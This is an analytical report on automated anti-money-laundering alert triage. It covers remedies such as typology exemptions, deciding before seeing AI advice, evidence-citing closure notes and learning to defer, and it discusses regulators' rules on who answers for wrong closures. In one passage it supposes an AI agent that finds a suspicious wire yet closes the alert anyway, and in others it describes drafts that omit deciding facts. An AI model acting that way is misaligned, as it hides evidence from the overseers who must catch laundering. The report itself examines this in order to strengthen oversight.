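Once the produce company's bank finds that its triage model closes 12 of its 20 reportable funnel-account alerts each month, it can stop the model from closing alerts under the funnel-account rule. Other remedies change what reviewers see, which alerts they get, or how much work it takes to escalate an alert. Several have experimental support, but most of the evidence comes from studies of image reading, puzzles and simulated fraud, not from people who review laundering alerts.

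### Limits on what software may close

Exempting the funnel-account rule from automatic closure returns 120 alerts a month to reviewers, which increases their caseload by 3 per cent, from 4,000 to 4,120. If reviewers keep 80 per cent of the reportable alerts open, the bank recovers about ten of the 12 lost cases. Ten per cent of the returned alerts are reportable, close to the 12 per cent in the rest of the queue, so reviewing them is a good use of reviewers' time.

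Further exemptions prevent fewer wrongful closures for the reviewer time they take, because the model's other 5,880 closures contain only 13 reportable alerts. Suppose the bank exempts its remaining typologies one by one, starting with those where the model wrongly closes the most reportable alerts, and its 25 reviewers still have a total of 4,000 hours a month. The table uses an invented split of the 13 alerts across these typologies.

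| Exemption added | Alerts returned | Reportable among them | Reviewers' queue | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 60 min |
| Funnel accounts | 120 | 12 | 4,120 | 58 min |
| Five more typologies | 1,000 | 6 | 5,120 | 47 min |
| Ten more typologies | 2,000 | 5 | 7,120 | 34 min |
| All remaining alerts | 2,880 | 2 | 10,000 | 24 min |

Reviewers read ten returned funnel-account alerts for each reportable one, but 167 for each reportable alert in the next five typologies. Exempting those five as well would cut review time from 58 to 47 minutes per alert. The queue contains 487 reportable alerts after the first exemption, and the five typologies would add six, of which reviewers would catch about five. If the shorter review time lowered recall on the other 487 by one percentage point, the bank would lose about as many cases as it gained. The bank would need about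 six more reviewers to avoid the cut.

A second benefit of an exemption is that the next model learns from people's decisions on all 150 funnel-account alerts, instead of from automatic closures that nobody checked. But if reviewers have always accepted "cash-intensive business" as an explanation, they will make the same mistake the software did. They may also give the returned alerts little attention if the screen still shows a low score. And exempting a rule doesn't help detect activity that never raised an alert.

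### Deciding before seeing the advice

Returning an alert to a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer then accepts a drafted closure note. The bank could hide the draft until the reviewer records a provisional decision. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking during a decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

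On questions the AI got wrong, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw the advice immediately and 27 per cent for those with a forcing step. Forcing steps therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. But across all the questions they made no significant difference, with 57 per cent correct compared with 56 per cent for immediate advice. That implies people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a forced wait.

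Participants tended to be best at resisting wrong advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank should therefore expect complaints about a forcing step that works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much friction can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied professionals looking for something rare, which is closer to reviewing alerts than choosing ingredients is. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, about 7 per cent of which were present. One group saw the AI's output along with the image, and the other saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

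The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they also rejected some good advice. Deciding first did not lengthen the task, which suggests that a bank could adopt it at little cost. But when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A reviewer who has already entered "close" might dismiss a recommendation to escalate without asking a colleague.

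*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal verdicts that more clearly support deciding before seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, people's verdicts fitted the testimony better if they decided before seeing its advice. Seeing correct advice first seemed to help in one experiment, but the benefit was not significant in the larger one.

Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision may matter more when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. Under time pressure, participants who saw the recommendation before deciding were faster than the others and relied on it too much. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure.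 In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse when they did.

Having reviewers decide before they see the language-model tool's recommendation can prevent some wrongful closures and cause others, so the bank has to count both. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends closing 75 reportable alerts, and reviewers who decide first escalate 45 of them, up from 30 now. That gain disappears if they also close 15 more of the 400 alerts that the tool rightly recommends escalating, a change of less than four percentage points.

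The bank could avoid that trade-off by closing an alert only if the reviewer's first decision and the tool's recommendation are both to close it. If reviewers on their own recognise 80 per cent of reportable alerts, they would catch 60 of the 75, and 460 of the 475 would stay open. But investigators would receive all 200 of the tool's needless escalations, plus any that the reviewers add. These figures hold only if the tool's mistakes are no harder for people to spot than other reportable alerts, which is doubtful if reviewers and the tool have both learned to trust cash businesses.

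Reviewers can also get around the forcing step. About 88 per cent of the alerts in their queue should be closed, so they could enter "close" every time just to see the draft. The bank can check for this by logging which records a reviewer opens before entering the provisional decision.

### A closure note that lists what is missing

A draft that cites its evidence can make mistakes easier to notice. In the triage framework that Torres and colleagues tested, the language model receives labelled items of evidence, including bank policy, the customer's details, transactions and similar past cases. It must cite these items in its rationale and separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence. Another step then checks that each cited item exists and that amounts and dates match, and sends faulty drafts back for correction.

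The produce company's closure note would list its profile as a cash-intensive wholesaler as evidence for closing, the distance between the branches as evidence against, and proof of sales in the Midwest as missing. A reviewer who sees that nobody has found that proof has a reason to pause, which the usual one-sentence rationale doesn't provide.

The framework also changes key facts, because a model can cite real evidence without relying on it. If the tool cites sales in Chicago as its reason for closing the alert, but deleting them doesn't change the recommendation, they were probably not the reason. The framework counts a changed fact as a valid test only if a separate set of rules or a scoring model also responds to it. A scoring model trained on reviewers' old closures could overlook the same things as the tool.

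The main data were 20,000 synthetic alerts and over 16 million synthetic transactions, modelled on confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. In the table, precision is the share of recommended escalations that were correct, and the last column gives the share of rationale sentences that the cited evidence supported.

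| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 18% | 78% | 0.29 | – |
| Decision trees | 42% | 66% | 0.51 | – |
| Graph model | 46% | 71% | 0.56 | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 0.41 | 54% |
| With retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 0.59 | 83% |
| With evidence and changed-fact tests | 53% | 75% | 0.62 | 88% |

Retrieved evidence accounts for most of the improvement over the language model alone. It reduced the rate of invented policy claims from 14 to 5 per cent, and the changed-fact tests reduced it further, to 2 per cent. The tests did more to tie the rationale to the decision. When the researchers removed a key item of evidence, the full framework responded appropriately 76 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent without the tests.

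The framework missed slightly more suspicious alerts than the simple rules did. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would escalate 78 along with about 355 false alarms, while the framework would escalate 75 along with about 67 false alarms. Many banks would accept that trade, but it mainly saves work. At 75 per cent recall, the produce company's bank would fail to escalate 125 of its 500 reportable alerts. Some of those might get the framework's middle recommendation, "monitor", but the published results don't separate them from dismissals.

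The study has other weaknesses. It doesn't name the language models, combines results from different datasets, and gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. It refers to a section on the changed-fact tests, but that section doesn't exist. The past-case notes came from the synthetic data, and real investigators' notes are likely to be messier. Most importantly, no human reviewers took part, so the study didn't test the sensible idea that a list of missing evidence helps people catch wrongful closures.

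The checks also require several language model runs per alert. To save money, Torres and colleagues suggest using the full framework only for high-risk or ambiguous alerts. That would exclude the funnel accounts that the triage model scored as low risk. A bank worried about wrongful closures should instead run the checks on proposed closures, starting with the typologies where recall is poor.

### Sending the right alerts to people

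Learning to defer is a method for deciding which cases a model should handle and which should go to a person. The basic rule is to pass a case to the person if they are at least as likely as the model to get it right (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*).

This rule would leave the funnel accounts with the software. Of the 120 alerts that the bank's triage model closes, 10 per cent are reportable, so closing them all is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer who keeps open 80 per cent of the reportable alerts and needlessly escalates 15 per cent of the rest is right about 85 per cent of the time. But if a needless escalation counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the expected harm per alert is 1.0 for the software and 0.34 for the reviewer. A version of the rule that weighted the two errors this way would give these alerts to the reviewer.

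Even this version depends on an accurate estimate of risk. If the model has learned from old closures to estimate that only 1 per cent of these alerts are reportable, it calculates a cost of 0.10 for the software and 0.17 for the reviewer, so the software keeps closing them.

Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, has developed a method for assigning alerts to teams of analysts with limited time. The method, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), first estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. A solver then assigns a batch of alerts to reduce the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. Without capacity limits, the method might send every alert to the best analyst, a problem that *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) identified.

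Alves and colleagues tested the method on alerts from a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1 per cent of them fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each took about a tenth of the alerts. The method reduced errors, weighted by severity, by an average of 8.4 per cent across six scenarios. In one scenario, where missing a fraud was weighted about 88 times as heavily as rejecting an honest applicant, it did no better than random assignment. Some banks might consider a missed laundering case that serious. But with the same weights and a higher alert rate, the method beat random assignment, so the weighting alone doesn't explain the failure.

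The analysts were simulated because suitable records of real ones are scarce. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) reported that no public dataset existed for this use in financial fraud, and introduced one with 50 synthetic analysts. Real reviewers' mistakes may be harder to predict than those of simulated analysts.

A bank would also need to know when its reviewers had been wrong, which it can't learn from closed alerts alone. It would have to estimate their weaknesses from seeded cases or full second investigations, and it might have few of either that involve funnel accounts.

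Deferral can also distort incentives. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analysts may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving each analyst some randomly assigned cases so that managers can compare their performance fairly.

Newer methods try to account for tiredness. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate a person who warms up and then tires as the workload grows, and their system accounts for this when deciding whether the person or the AI should handle the next image. Mou and colleagues instead track whether the person's recent decisions were right. Both methods beat versions that assume constant human performance, but the people in both tests were simulated.

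Handing alerts to software when reviewers tire could increase wrongful closures. In the afternoon, the software might close an alert on a funnel account that a reviewer would have examined in the morning. Fatigue also doesn't always make people miss more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83 to 72 per cent between early and late morning, which means more false alarms rather than more missed cancers.

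A laundering alert can usually wait until the next day, when the reviewer has rested. Fraud alerts on instant payments can't, and *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of such payments, treats an alert as lost if nobody reviews it before the payment settles. Tracking recent accuracy would also be difficult. Mou and colleagues tested delayed and missing feedback, but a bank would have almost no feedback on closures.

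### Grouping related alerts

Even a good reviewer can't help much if the alert contains only a third of the pattern. In the earlier example of an owner who spreads deposits across three companies, grouping alerts by owner would send all three to the same reviewer. A bank could also link accounts through shared addresses, devices or recipients.

The decision rule shows why grouping alerts might help. If 5 per cent of all alerts are reportable, and the facts of each alert are twice as common among reportable alerts as among the rest, each alert has about a 10 per cent chance of being reportable. If the group's combined pattern is 40 times as common, the group's chance is about 68 per cent. These ratios are invented, but counting an account's connections did raise recall in Naser Eddin and colleagues' tests on real bank data. That is evidence that connections contain useful information, but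 it doesn't show that people make better decisions about grouped alerts.

The bank should group related alerts before the triage model closes any. The model closes 80 per cent of funnel-account alerts. If closures were independent, three related alerts would all reach a reviewer less than 1 per cent of the time, and the model would close all three about half the time. In practice, similar alerts probably get similar scores, which makes it more likely that all three are closed.

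Grouping alerts can also save work. If the 4,000 alerts in the reviewers' queue form 3,000 groups, and reading the customer's profile and account history takes 20 minutes, reading these once per group instead of once per alert would save about 333 hours a month. Reviewers would spend some of that time checking the links between accounts.

If alerts are grouped into one case, one wrong decision can close several. Links between alerts can also be misleading, because hundreds of unrelated companies may use the same formation agent's address, and a reviewer who receives them all as one case may skim it. Grouping repeat alerts by customer could also recreate the flaw in Rabobank's "Verified List" if an explanation accepted in March automatically covered activity in April. The reviewer should have to confirm that the explanation accounts for the new activity.

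### Making escalation affordable

Reviewers who notice a suspicious pattern may still close the alert if escalating it takes an extra 40 minutes. A randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports reducing that difference. The 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labelling data, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Labelling data is simpler than reviewing alerts, but reviewers given a drafted closure note are similarly tempted to accept it to save effort.

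A bank could equalise the paperwork by making closing harder or escalating easier. Adding 40 minutes to each of about 3,500 closures would take over 2,300 hours a month, the work of about 15 reviewers. Moving the longer write-up of 500 escalations to the investigators would shift 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. Reviewers would then fill in the same short form whether they closed or escalated a case, covering what they opened, what explains the activity and what is missing.

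Equal paperwork can also lead reviewers to escalate too many alerts. For the purely self-interested reviewer described earlier, missing a reportable alert is equivalent to losing 24 minutes. In a queue where 12 per cent of alerts are reportable, closing an average alert is therefore equivalent to losing about three minutes. An escalation form that takes four minutes longer than the closure form is enough to discourage this reviewer from escalating, but if the forms take equally long, the reviewer has a reason to escalate everything. The bank therefore needs to give feedback on needless escalations as well as misses. If reviewers escalate an extra 1 per cent of the non-reportable alerts, they add about 35 investigations a month.

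Managers could also remove closure quotas and instead judge reviewers on seeded cases and on audits of the alerts they close and escalate. Reviews would probably take longer. If the average review takes 66 minutes instead of 60, the 25 reviewers finish about 3,640 alerts a month and leave about 360 unreviewed. Unless the bank added two or three reviewers, it would build up a backlog like Coinbase's.

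Habits may also outlast the quota. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off between five-minute blocks. Once participants had worked under pressure, their behaviour stayed fairly stable after it ended. A short puzzle session can't show how long such habits would last at a bank, but it suggests that managers should measure recall after abolishing a quota rather than assume it has recovered.

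Staffing set by risk reverses U.S. Bank's approach, which fitted the number of alerts to the number of investigators. The bank would first use its samples of closures and below-threshold activity to decide which alerts need a person, then work out how many people that takes:

reviewers needed = alerts a month × hours per alert / 160

At an hour per alert, exempting funnel accounts from automatic closure requires 26 reviewers, exempting five more typologies requires 32, and ending automatic closure requires 63. Managers can use this calculation to compare the added staff with the added detections. In this example, the extra six reviewers would find about five more reportable alerts a month, and the bank could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere. It could also manipulate the calculation by describing alerts as low risk whenever it can't afford to review them. Independent sampling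 would make that easier to detect, unless managers stop the sampling, as they did at U.S. Bank.

### Matching the design to the cause

In the table, "argued for" means that the case made here rests on reasoning or invented figures.

| Design | Cause it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typology exemptions | A triage model gives low scores to reportable alerts of one kind | Argued for |
| Decision before advice | Reviewers follow wrong recommendations | Tested in similar tasks, including veterinary X-rays |
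| Cited, contradicting and missing evidence | Drafts contain unsupported claims or hide gaps | Tested on synthetic anti-money-laundering alerts, without human reviewers |
| Learning to defer | The wrong person or software decides a difficult alert | Tested in a similar task, with synthetic fraud data and simulated analysts |
| Alert grouping | A pattern spreads across several alerts | Argued for; a related use of account links raised a model's recall on real bank alerts |
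| Equal paperwork | Escalating takes more effort than closing | Tested in a similar task, in which extra effort discouraged corrections |
| No closure quotas | Time pressure discourages careful review | Argued for; puzzle and pathology experiments tested time pressure |
| Staffing set by risk | The bank limits alerts to suit its headcount | Argued for, based on enforcement cases |

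## Who answers for an alert that software closed?

A bank is still legally responsible for an alert after its software has closed it. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) notes that hiring an outside firm doesn't relieve a bank of its duties, and applies the same standard to automation. It is much less clear which person at the bank should answer for a wrong closure. The rules below come from official texts and lawyers' summaries of them. Few of these sources mention automatic closure, so how they apply to it is mostly inference.

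### When the reporting deadline starts

A US bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect at that point, it can delay filing to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. FinCEN and the federal banking agencies state these limits in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

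Suppose the funnel-account rule flags the produce company on 3 March, and a reviewer finds the wire to the textile manufacturer on 10 March. The bank already has a suspect, so it has 30 days from then, until 9 April, to file its report. If software closes the alert on 3 March, nobody detects the activity and the 30-day period may never start. The bank might still be penalised. FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank for late reports that included activity its investigators had not seen because the bank limited its alerts.

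An AI agent makes the starting date harder to determine. It might retrieve the wire, note that the payment doesn't fit a produce business, and close the alert anyway. The bank's log would have contained the suspicious facts since 3 March, and a regulator could argue that the bank detected them that day even though no employee read the log. The guidance doesn't address whether detection by software counts.

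Banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up cash to avoid that report is called structuring. In the same guidance, FinCEN and the agencies explained that transactions near $10,000 don't require a SAR by themselves, and that the bank must at least have reason to suspect the customer was trying to avoid the report. A reviewer who reads only the nine deposits could cite this guidance to close the alert. But structuring can take place over several days and at several banks, and the wire and the distance between the branches are further reasons for suspicion. A tool that drafts "no evidence of intent" without opening the outgoing payments has not checked them for that evidence.

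### What the bank must write down

Under the October 2025 guidance, a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a SAR. If it chooses to document one, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may call for more detail. FinCEN had previously encouraged such records without requiring them.

New York requires more of the institutions its state regulator supervises. Its transaction monitoring rule, Part 504, requires written protocols for investigating alerts. In the version published by Justia, current to March 2024, the protocols must cover how the institution decides which alerts lead to a report, which departments and individuals make that decision, and how they document it. The rule sets no minimum length for this documentation, so a reason code and one sentence might comply. But a bank that closes alerts automatically has to work out whom to name.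 The most sensible choice is probably the manager who approved the cut-off score, since nobody else decided that those alerts should close.

Part 504 also covers how institutions generate alerts. An institution must set thresholds designed to detect laundering, document the assumptions behind them, and keep checking that they are suitable. It must test the system end to end before and after introducing it, and fund it well enough to comply. Limits on alerts based on headcount, like U.S. Bank's, would be hard to defend under these requirements.

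If the institution finds something that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and let the regulator inspect that record. The rule also requires a board resolution or a senior officer's compliance finding every year. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Are Banks Bracing for Tougher Compliance?* describes this requirement as a way to make senior executives accountable.

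### Validation guidance that leaves out agents

Validating a model means checking whether it performs as expected and where it fails. In April 2026, US regulators replaced the guidance banks had used for this since 2011. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also superseded a 2021 statement written for anti-money-laundering models. Regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

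The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers only some of the software at the produce company's bank. It covers the triage model, which uses statistics to estimate risk. It probably doesn't cover the funnel-account rule, because it excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the tool that drafts closure notes or an agent that closes alerts itself. The bank must decide on suitable controls for these under its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of such systems.

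The guidance recommends comparing the triage model's outputs with real-world outcomes. The bank can do that for closed alerts only by investigating a sample of them.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to get the model changed. It applies these principles to vendors' models too, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. But the guidance isn't enforceable in itself. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in an unsafe practice.

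### The proposed change to US programme rules

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform of the anti-money-laundering programmes that firms must run, and it took comments until 9 June. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described those rules as proposals on 26 October. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, the rules will take effect 12 months after it issues them, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

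The proposal would require a firm to establish a suitable programme and, separately, to carry it out "in all material respects". National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that FinCEN accepts no firm can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve's version would focus supervision on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

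Wrongly closing the produce company's alert would therefore probably not count as a failure of the programme. It is harder to say whether closing 12 of 20 reportable funnel-account alerts every month would count as one. The bank could argue that the model keeps 95 per cent of all reportable alerts open. A supervisor could respond that the model consistently misses most cases of a typology that FinCEN has publicised since 2014. The supervisor's argument seems stronger, but the supervisor can make it only if someone has measured recall by typology.

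Understaffing is a clearer case. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists consistently failing to carry out controls because of inadequate resources as an example of material failure under the proposal. That would cover a bank that limits its alerts to what its staff can handle, but it might not cover a bank that buys an AI agent and clears every alert on time while closing many of them wrongly, because on paper that bank has enough resources.

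The proposal would also let firms direct more effort to higher-risk customers and activities and less to lower-risk ones. This is sensible if a firm assesses risk well. But if its triage model wrongly rates funnel accounts as low risk, the firm could cite the model's scores as its reason for not checking them.

### Rules in Europe and Singapore

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), as adopted, applies to most firms from 10 July 2027. Article 76 allows firms to make decisions using automated processes, including AI. It requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how thoroughly the firm checks a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a suspicion report.

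Closing an alert is not on that list. A lawyer could argue that it amounts to a decision to maintain the relationship, but the list seems to be mainly about how firms treat their customers. On that reading, the regulation protects the produce company from losing its account through a machine's mistake, but doesn't require a person to check a machine's decision to clear the company.

The regulation's record-keeping rules are stricter than US federal guidance. A firm must assess activity for suspicion using the facts it has, and record the information it considered and the result, even if it doesn't file a report. It is uncertain whether a low triage score would count as such an assessment. If it does, a record containing only the score would show little of the information the firm considered.

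The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest duties only to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but does not name banks' monitoring for money laundering, so those duties would not normally apply to a triage model. One such duty is to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. The produce company's bank would have to adopt that safeguard voluntarily.

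In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 gives individual employees a duty to report. Someone at a regulated firm can go to prison for failing to report laundering if information they received at work gave them reasonable grounds to suspect it. A reviewer who approves a closure note that mentions the wire has arguably received that information, but no employee has received it if software closes the alert without anyone seeing it. The FCA has chosen to regulate AI through existing rules, including those that make senior managers accountable for their areas.

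Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, published general principles for AI in finance in 2018. The principles make firms accountable for models they buy as well as those they build, and call for an appropriate internal authority to approve the use of AI in decisions. A bank that applied the approval principle to alerts would have a named approver for automatic closure.

### When a person makes the final decision

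Firms can keep a reviewer formally in charge by having them approve every closure. At the produce company's bank, the language-model tool recommends closing 3,400 alerts a month, 75 of them reportable. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each could approve them all in about 28 hours. At 24 minutes each, the average before the bank introduced its triage model, they would take 1,360 hours, a month's work for between eight and nine full-time reviewers. The bank saves that time because reviewers no longer repeat the investigation, so it can't fairly blame them for missing facts that only an investigation would reveal.

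Thirty seconds is sometimes enough for a reviewer to compare two dates of birth, or to confirm that the file contains proof of the produce company's sales in Chicago. But that depends on the deciding fact being on the screen. If the draft leaves out the wire, the reviewer has to suspect that something is missing, open the outgoing payments and read them, with the next alert already in the queue.

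Personal responsibility can make people careful. But reviewers who can be punished for a miss and have no time to investigate will protect themselves by escalating whatever they can't check. Investigators then get the work the tool was supposed to save them, or managers press reviewers to stop escalating.

A bank can use its logs and seeded cases to test whether its reviewers are making the decisions themselves. If they approve most drafts within seconds, rarely open the payments and miss most of the seeded cases, the tool's drafts are in practice the final decisions. The manager who set up the process should then answer for the misses. This is an argument about fairness, and a court or regulator might still hold the reviewer responsible.

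### The dispute over lighter records

Banks have long complained about having to justify decisions not to file suspicious activity reports. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, John Hurley, a US Treasury undersecretary, acknowledged their complaint of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation". In announcing the new guidance, FinCEN (2025) quoted him as wanting to move resources from low-value activity to the most significant threats.

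If the produce company's bank files 500 SARs a month and, like the large banks surveyed in 2018, files on 42 per cent of its cases, it decides not to file on about 690 cases a month. Writing up those decisions takes about 288 hours, at FinCEN's estimate of 25 minutes each. The bank could use that time to re-examine about 718 closed alerts, enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that its triage model closed by mistake.

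The industry also has a good argument for automatic closure. Outside the funnel-account rule, only about one in 450 closures is reportable, so reviewers' time is better spent on suspicious alerts. FinCEN (2026) makes a similar case for its proposed programme rule, which it presents as a move away from "check-the-box" compliance.

The argument against lighter records is that a closure without a useful record is harder to correct. Someone who re-examines the produce company's alert needs to know whether the first reviewer saw the wire and dismissed it or never opened the payments. A reviewer who dismissed the wire may need training, but if the reviewer never opened the payments, the bank may need to change the screen or the quota. Lighter records also make it cheaper not to file, which could reduce both needless reports and useful ones, and the bank might not spend the savings on checking closures.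 *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether FinCEN's proposal will make supervision smarter or weaker.

Much of this disagreement concerns written explanations, which are the least useful part of the record now that a language model can write a fluent page for any decision. A log of the records that a reviewer or agent opened is harder to embellish, and it costs almost nothing to keep once the bank has built the logging system. The bank could cut the explanation to a sentence and keep the log, the score, the model version and the original draft. This would save most of the time the industry wants back, and an auditor would still have enough to find out what went wrong.

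### The penalty on Michael LaFontaine

Regulators have held at least one individual responsible for suppressed alerts. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. Subordinates had warned him about the bank's limits on alerts and the staff shortage. The OCC had also warned the bank several times that basing such limits on staffing could lead to enforcement action, and FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for the same practice.

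FinCEN penalised LaFontaine because he had the authority to deal with the problem, knew about it and did too little. He could be liable without closing an alert himself. At the produce company's bank, the closest equivalent would be a manager who approves the triage model's cut-off, learns from a sample that the model closes 12 of 20 reportable funnel-account alerts, and leaves the cut-off in place. The reviewers who never saw those alerts would bear much less responsibility.

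The case would be weaker against a manager who had seen only the model's 95 per cent overall recall. Unlike a cap tied to headcount, which is visibly a way to save work, a cut-off with good test results looks like careful risk management. Managers therefore have a reason not to order the sample, as at U.S. Bank. Part 504 partly removes this excuse by requiring an institution to test its system whether or not its managers want to know the result. A bank could go further and record, for each automatic-closure setting, who approved it, what miss rate they accepted for each typology, and when someone last checked.
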